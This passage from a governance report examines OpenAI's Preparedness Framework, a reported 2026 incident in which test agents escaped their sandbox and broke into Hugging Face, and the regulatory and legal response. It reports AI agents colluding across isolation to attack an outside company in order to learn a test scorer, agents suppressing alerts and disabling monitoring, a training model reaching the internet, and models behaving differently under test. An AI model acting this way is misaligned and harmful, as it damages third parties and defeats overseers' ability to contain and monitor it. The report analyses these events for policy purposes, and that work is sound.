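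In the edit most relevant to the accident, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) to a list of research topics, which have no capability thresholds of their own. It did so because it thought the ways autonomy could cause severe harm were not yet well enough understood. AI self-improvement stayed on its main list.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

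Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked.

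OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported.

The framework had described this danger quite well. Its entry on High cyber ability warns that a model that can also act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring. An appendix lists oversight of agents' actions and limits on internet access as possible safeguards, but it is only illustrative, so it did not require their use.

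The binding requirements were mostly about deployment. A model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". The framework doesn't say whether a large test, such as the one with 1,200 agents, counts as a deployment. OpenAI's more recent account treats research and internal deployment as different stages, which suggests that a test doesn't count. The framework can also cover a model during development if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk, but that provision doesn't help when OpenAI underestimates the risk.

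OpenAI's framework requires certain security controls, including separate networks and isolated workloads, for models with High ability that are still in development. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk. If the July model was rated High, the framework did require isolation and the isolation failed, so better wording would not have fixed that part of the problem.

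The framework also calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to show what an attacker could get out of it. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it removes one protection just when testers are asking the model to do something dangerous. The framework sets no special containment rule for such tests.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, after retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its products "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". If OpenAI is right, it had suitable protections and used them in its products, where the framework clearly required them, but not in its tests. A compliance culture would explain this pattern, because people would protect what the rule covered and not ask about the rest, but so would Pachocki's account. We could tell the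 two explanations apart by finding out whether anyone had proposed monitoring the tests and been told that the framework didn't require it.

OpenAI's companion document did cover loss of control two months before the break-in. Its definition includes conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. But the document applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases".

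Other developers probably had the same gap. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, argues that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development.

### Which steps the text required

OpenAI took the following steps in 2026. In every case its practice changed before the framework's text did.

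| Date | Step | Did version 2 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Says Astra, its next model, may be Critical; pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules | Yes to extra safeguards; a full halt is arguable |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week training pause, a hold on its largest planned run, and a rewrite of the framework | No to a general pause; the text expected an update before any model became Critical |
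| 1–3 September | Rates Astra Critical, then releases it with limits on its cyber abilities | Yes to the rating and to safeguards before release |
| From 20 September | Stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | No, only a review of safeguards that aren't working |
| 28 September | Publishes guidelines on safety cases for training | No |
| Late September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports | Arguable |
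| 18 November | Describes safety reviews between stages of development | Yes for deployment, mostly no for research |
| After 29 September | Signs agreements with four outside evaluators | No, the text leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion |

### Astra reaches the top level

Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI called its August finding preliminary and paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements.

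Eleven days later OpenAI announced wider pauses, which SecurityWeek attributes to both Astra's possible rating and the July break-in. They included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and a hold on the largest planned training run. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had also paused research in which frontier models could run code or use the internet, though some of it had resumed under tighter controls. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

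It is debatable whether OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra. The framework requires a halt on development only for Critical models, and OpenAI could argue that Astra was not rated Critical in August. However, the framework's companion document says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Under that more cautious practice, OpenAI should have halted development on 7 August until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level.

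OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The company accepted that its limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

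In Version 2, written in 2025, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had 25 days between the first warning and the confirmed rating, and announced a rewrite during that time, but it released Astra under the old text. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. Without the update, though, the published framework describes a High standard in some detail but has no Critical standard, so an outsider can't use it to check whether Astra's protections were good enough.

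The Michael Dukakis Institute, which is promoting its own public register of AI capabilities, makes a related criticism. It says OpenAI disclosed "unusually well", but points out that OpenAI itself chose the threshold, designed the scale and did the assessment.

### Who does the work

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts and notes that the new arrangement is not in dispute. Senior staff in separate teams are responsible for biology and for cyber, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety.

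The beta framework promised a dedicated team to run evaluations and bring the results together. Version 2 gives oversight to the Safety Advisory Group and safety leaders and assigns no duties to a Preparedness team by name, so breaking up that team would not have violated it. Constantin worries that no single team now sees the whole picture, a problem that resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. Having the teams share a manager reduces this danger. But the July failure was in containment and monitoring, which affect every subject, and dividing the work by subject could leave no one clearly responsible for them.

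### Safety cases for training runs

On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access, which should have been impossible. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Version 2 of the framework says only that the company will check the evidence and review its safeguards when they don't work as expected.

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommendations:

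- Staff check training data by hand as well as with AI, so that training doesn't reward a model for cheating.
- Developers track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which this blocks further work.
- A live monitoring system alerts someone on call, and can pause a run automatically before it does harm.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can edit.

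The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so they fit the September incident, which happened in training, better than the July one, which happened in a test.

The guidelines would also change who can stop a run. Under version 2, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's advice. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under the guidelines several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each reviewer should have a veto.

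Suppose three reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. If any one of them can stop the run, they catch the flaw 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under a majority vote. But they also block more harmless runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 per cent of harmless runs, together they stop 27 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, which is optimistic when they all read the same document and work for the same company.

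The executives responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This will help if reviewers consider whether the run was safe and whether people reported problems. If they mostly consider whether the safety case was finished on time, they will encourage the kind of work BAE Systems did on the Nimrod.

### A model held back, and reviews between stages

In late September the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks in internal tests. Version 2 of the framework gives OpenAI a reason to hold back such a model but does not clearly require it to. Under the framework, OpenAI can show that a powerful model is safe by arguing that it reliably follows instructions, and that argument would have failed here. But OpenAI can also use other arguments, such as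 good oversight or restricted access, so it could have tried to release the model with tighter controls.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system.

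Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and a separate new system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The July attack was spread over three days, so controls this fast would probably have cut it short if someone had acted on the alert.

OpenAI's November post says that its safety findings "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 makes that group responsible for assessing the safeguards on every deployment the framework covers. The post may be describing lesser decisions during research, or the group may have lost some of its role. A revised framework with a change log would make clear which is true.

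### Four outside evaluators

OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help analyse models during training.

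These agreements go well beyond version 2. OpenAI links them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September, so political pressure probably contributed. OpenAI made them while California was suing the company over such incidents.

Not all four assessors will act as auditors. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish its findings. METR's work on the largest run is closer to an audit and to what was missing in July. But OpenAI chose its assessors, as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors.

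### Is there a version 3?

There is no sign of a new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in September that it was still developing a framework to codify its safety-case practices. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the Preparedness Framework in terms of its 2025 methods. Version 2 calls for a review at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new version.

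OpenAI did revise a different document, its Model Spec. It published a new version on 29 October, reorganised around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. In this case the text changed before practice did, the reverse of what happened with the framework.

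OpenAI has a good reason to wait, because it expects its training guidelines to keep changing, and rules written in September might have needed rewriting by November. But if a practice exists only in a blog post, OpenAI can drop it without revising any document, and Zhu's method of comparing versions would not detect the change. The September guidelines also conflict with version 2 of the framework, which is apparently still in force. The guidelines give several people a veto over training, while version 2 leaves the final decision to the chief executive, and OpenAI has not said publicly which applies if they disagree.

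### Did it take an accident?

In one important respect, the history supports the view that OpenAI adapts only after an accident. In April 2025 it wrote down the danger of a model getting past its sandbox, but it did not make monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, or cut frontier training off from the live internet, until after July 2026.

By its own account, OpenAI has not always waited for an accident to force it to act. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company paused internal access to a model because staff had seen failures that its existing tests missed. The thresholds had also prompted action before. In its first notice about Astra, OpenAI says that as its models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, it strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and added security controls. It made similar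 preparations for cyber risks that December.

Astra is the best argument that the thresholds worked. OpenAI gave its own flagship the worst possible rating and restricted a product it wanted to sell. But it did so within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while the public and politicians were watching, so nobody can say whether it would have paused as much work because of the rating alone. The earlier preparations for High ratings are better evidence in that respect, because they did not follow an accident, but they required much less sacrifice.

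The thresholds seem to have worked for dangers that OpenAI had defined and could measure, but they did little about a model that misbehaved while OpenAI was still finding out what the model could do. There is little sign that attachment to the written framework slowed the response, since OpenAI was monitoring all of Astra's tool use by 7 August, 25 days after the attack ended.

On 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring every developer to prove its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. A developer relying on it could underestimate a model, as OpenAI did in July.

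## Laws that require frameworks to be published, followed and updated

OpenAI's leaders have asked for a law that would make developers prove their safeguards are adequate. The laws already in force mostly require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it regularly, which is easier to check. These laws turn a company's own promises into legal duties. A company might respond by promising less, or the duty to review might keep its framework up to date.

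### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier AI models, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block. Its framework duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must describe how it tests for catastrophic risk, sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides when to revise the framework. Companies largely choose how strict their frameworks are.

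The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models. One way providers can show that they comply is by following the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | The developer must comply with what it has published | The signatory must put it into practice, and record any failures to follow it and the reasons |
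| Reviewing it | At least once a year | At least every twelve months, and sooner if there is good reason to doubt that it is adequate or that staff follow it |
| Explaining a change | New text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed, and a copy to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
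| Enforcement | By the state attorney general, since January 2026 | By the European Commission, since August 2026 |

SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, as *Silent Revision* points out, so the developer is the first to decide whether an edit counts as one. British offshore operators also classify their own changes, but their material revisions have no effect until the regulator accepts them. In California a developer can loosen a rule with immediate effect. It could double the time between tests on Monday, launch a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later.

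The Code has stricter rules on revision. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art, so a company can't comply just by following a weak one. A serious incident, or a large change in how a company develops its models, can also require an assessment before the next yearly one is due. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of event this rule was meant for. But the public sees less under the Code than under SB 53, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to deal with the risk.

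New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement, but only from 2028.

### Why liability might reward vague text

Under a law that enforces each company's own framework, a developer that tests more can have a worse compliance record. If a developer promises to test its models every three months and completes four tests in a year, two of them late, it has broken its framework twice. A rival that promises one test a year and completes it on time has complied fully, although it tested a quarter as often. A lawyer advising the first developer would probably suggest promising one test a year, or promising to test "regularly".

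An early dispute shows how vague wording in a framework can help a developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks edits to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyber ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods.

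The allegation has not led to a public ruling, and OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start. But clearer wording could have left the company without this defence. OpenAI has not issued a new version of the framework since, so the disputed wording remains.

The fines in SB 53 are too small to give a large company much reason to weaken its framework. If the state could prove that one of the first developer's two late tests was a violation, the penalty would be at most $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the framework duties cover, and much less for the leading developers. Bad publicity, a court order that delays a launch, or a lawsuit from investors could cost far more, and a company's lawyers will worry about those too.

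The evidence so far for the liability argument is limited. Frameworks were already becoming vaguer before SB 53 took effect. For instance, xAI and Google DeepMind both made some of their commitments less definite in the second half of 2025. Both companies could see regulation coming and may have been preparing for it, but they may also simply have wanted more freedom.

Meta's April 2026 revision is evidence against the argument. Meta added 57 commitments after SB 53 had made breaking them punishable. It may have added some because the law lists topics that a framework must cover, in which case legal pressure can produce longer frameworks as well as vaguer ones.

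### Does mandatory review force revision?

Supporters of these laws can reply that a developer can't write a vague document once and forget it, because it must review the document every year and explain any material change. An auditor could then ask why the company has ignored a new danger, or why staff no longer follow the framework.

SB 53 requires a company to update its framework only "as appropriate", so the company can review the text, decide that nothing needs changing, and publish no new version. OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models several times in 2026 but left its April 2025 framework unchanged. An outsider can't tell whether a proper annual review found the text good enough or whether the review was a formality.

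Explanations have not become noticeably more complete either. Zhu compared revisions from before and after January 2026 and found no improvement in how many changes companies announced. This is unsurprising, since a company can justify a revision as a whole without listing every commitment it altered. Microsoft's switch to yearly discussions also suggests that a legal minimum can replace a stricter practice.

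Audits could do more, depending on what the auditor checks. If auditors check only whether a company followed its framework, they can easily verify "we test every three months", but a company that wrote "we test regularly" would almost never fail. Such audits would give companies more reason to write vaguely. Auditors who check whether the framework is adequate would have a reason to object to vague text, but they would need to know a great deal about the models. The Code separates the assessment of adequacy from the assessment of adherence, but the company carries out both itself.

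A law that lets the developer choose and pay its auditor could also recreate the conflict of interest in Gujarat's factory audits. Some federal legislators have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure works well when a company is hiding something outsiders could understand if they saw it, such as the formula behind a tool that predicts reoffending. It works less well when an AI model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, because even the developer's complete records may then be misleading. Rost compares six systems of AI oversight using one analyst's ratings, and accepts that the comparison can't separate the effect of more capable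 AI from the effect of weaker institutions. The argument about tests is persuasive without the ratings, because a law can make a developer publish and follow its test procedure, but the results will reveal little about the risk if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

American regulation of medical devices offers a way to combine firm duties with frequent change. Rost describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, can approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device that will change after release. The manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make and how it will check them. An AI developer could similarly commit to testing every six months, and every three if scores start rising by more than two points a month. Adapting would then be part of following its framework, and the developer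 would have less reason to use vague terms such as "regularly". The FDA can approve such plans because its reviewers can still assess most of these devices, which usually do only one task.

### Anthropic's legal document and its voluntary one

A company can also avoid choosing between ambition and legal safety by writing two documents. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other regulations. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control over it, and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary account of best practice, even where the policy went beyond or differed from the law.

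The scaling policy had been Anthropic's main public commitment since 2023. The main change is that the company now presents the compliance framework as the document it must follow by law. Two months later it rewrote the scaling policy, dropping the implied pause and turning some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, the law did not require Anthropic to justify dropping the pause, although it published its reasons anyway. Whether the law is that narrow is uncertain, because it defines a framework broadly, as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and California could argue that the scaling policy also fits the definition. The Act also prohibits a company from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and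 made in good faith.

Legal force did not stop Anthropic from revising the compliance framework, which had reached its fourth version by July 2026. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy over the same months. The compliance framework's changelog lists individual changes, and Anthropic promises to update it, with justifications, within 30 days of any material change. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the document, and Zhu points out that readers can't verify the changes Anthropic reports.

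The withdrawal matters because the edits readers might question are the ones a changelog is most useful for finding, but also the ones a company has most reason to play down. Anthropic's old scaling policies are still public, often with redlines, so outsiders can check revisions to the voluntary policy more easily than revisions to the legally binding one. SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework but doesn't explicitly require it to keep the previous one available. Adding that requirement would place almost no burden on developers.

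Keeping two documents lets Anthropic set itself difficult goals, such as the jailbreak goal it met in October, without making failure illegal. But managers may come to treat the compliance framework as the only one that matters. One sign of this would be staff meeting its deadlines while missing those in the scaling policy.

OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Two of the leading developers therefore have separate documents, and a regulator who reads only the legal one may miss the promises that most affect a company's decisions.

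### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Reuters describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over such attacks. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so the state could still rely on a breach of another statute.

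OpenAI does not dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The state's more contentious allegations are about what the company knew and what it told people:

- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while deliberately removing safeguards during tests and training.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' systems.
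- It "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks.

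OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas.

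Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of compliance culture. If the state is right, OpenAI's staff departed from sound policies because the company wanted to move fast, and stricter compliance would have helped. But staff could have followed every policy and still been unprepared if the company underestimated its model, as OpenAI's chief scientist says it did. Internal messages from the weeks before the attack might show which account is more accurate.

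The state wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion.

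The lawsuit also changes the argument about vague text, because the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading claims in any document. A developer with a carefully hedged framework can still be liable for a confident blog post. This weakens the incentive to hedge only the framework, but gives lawyers a reason to hedge everything the company says about safety.

It may also discourage companies from admitting failures. According to the Associated Press, the state's evidence includes OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A state can hardly ignore such admissions, but other developers will notice how it used them. SB 53's good-faith exception is narrower than the Environmental Protection Agency's reduced penalties for self-reported violations,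 because it protects honest statements but doesn't excuse a company for breaking its framework.

### Other lawsuits and inquiries

In the same month, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, which may be one reason the groups used the older law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models.

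Much of the groups' introduction consists of the companies' own warnings. For example, they cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings show that a company knows about a danger, but not that it has handled it unlawfully. As private plaintiffs under this law, the groups must also show that they lost money or property.

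Several governments are still gathering information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says 15 states were demanding answers about the July attack. It also says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although the attack happened during an internal test, so even official allegations need checking. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The November lawsuit names only OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into the leading AI companies, and the European Commission has requested information. None of these steps is a finding that a company broke the law.

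No court appears to have decided whether a developer violated SB 53 by departing from its framework, or whether a particular edit was a material modification. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. Lawyers advising developers have to guess how strictly a court would read a phrase such as "large-scale internal deployment". If courts interpret such phrases according to their purpose, vague wording will protect companies less than it now seems to. California's case against OpenAI might not settle the question even if the state wins, because the court could decide the case solely on the claims about misleading statements and public nuisance. A settlement would probably leave the question open too, since companies that settle seldom admit to breaking the law.
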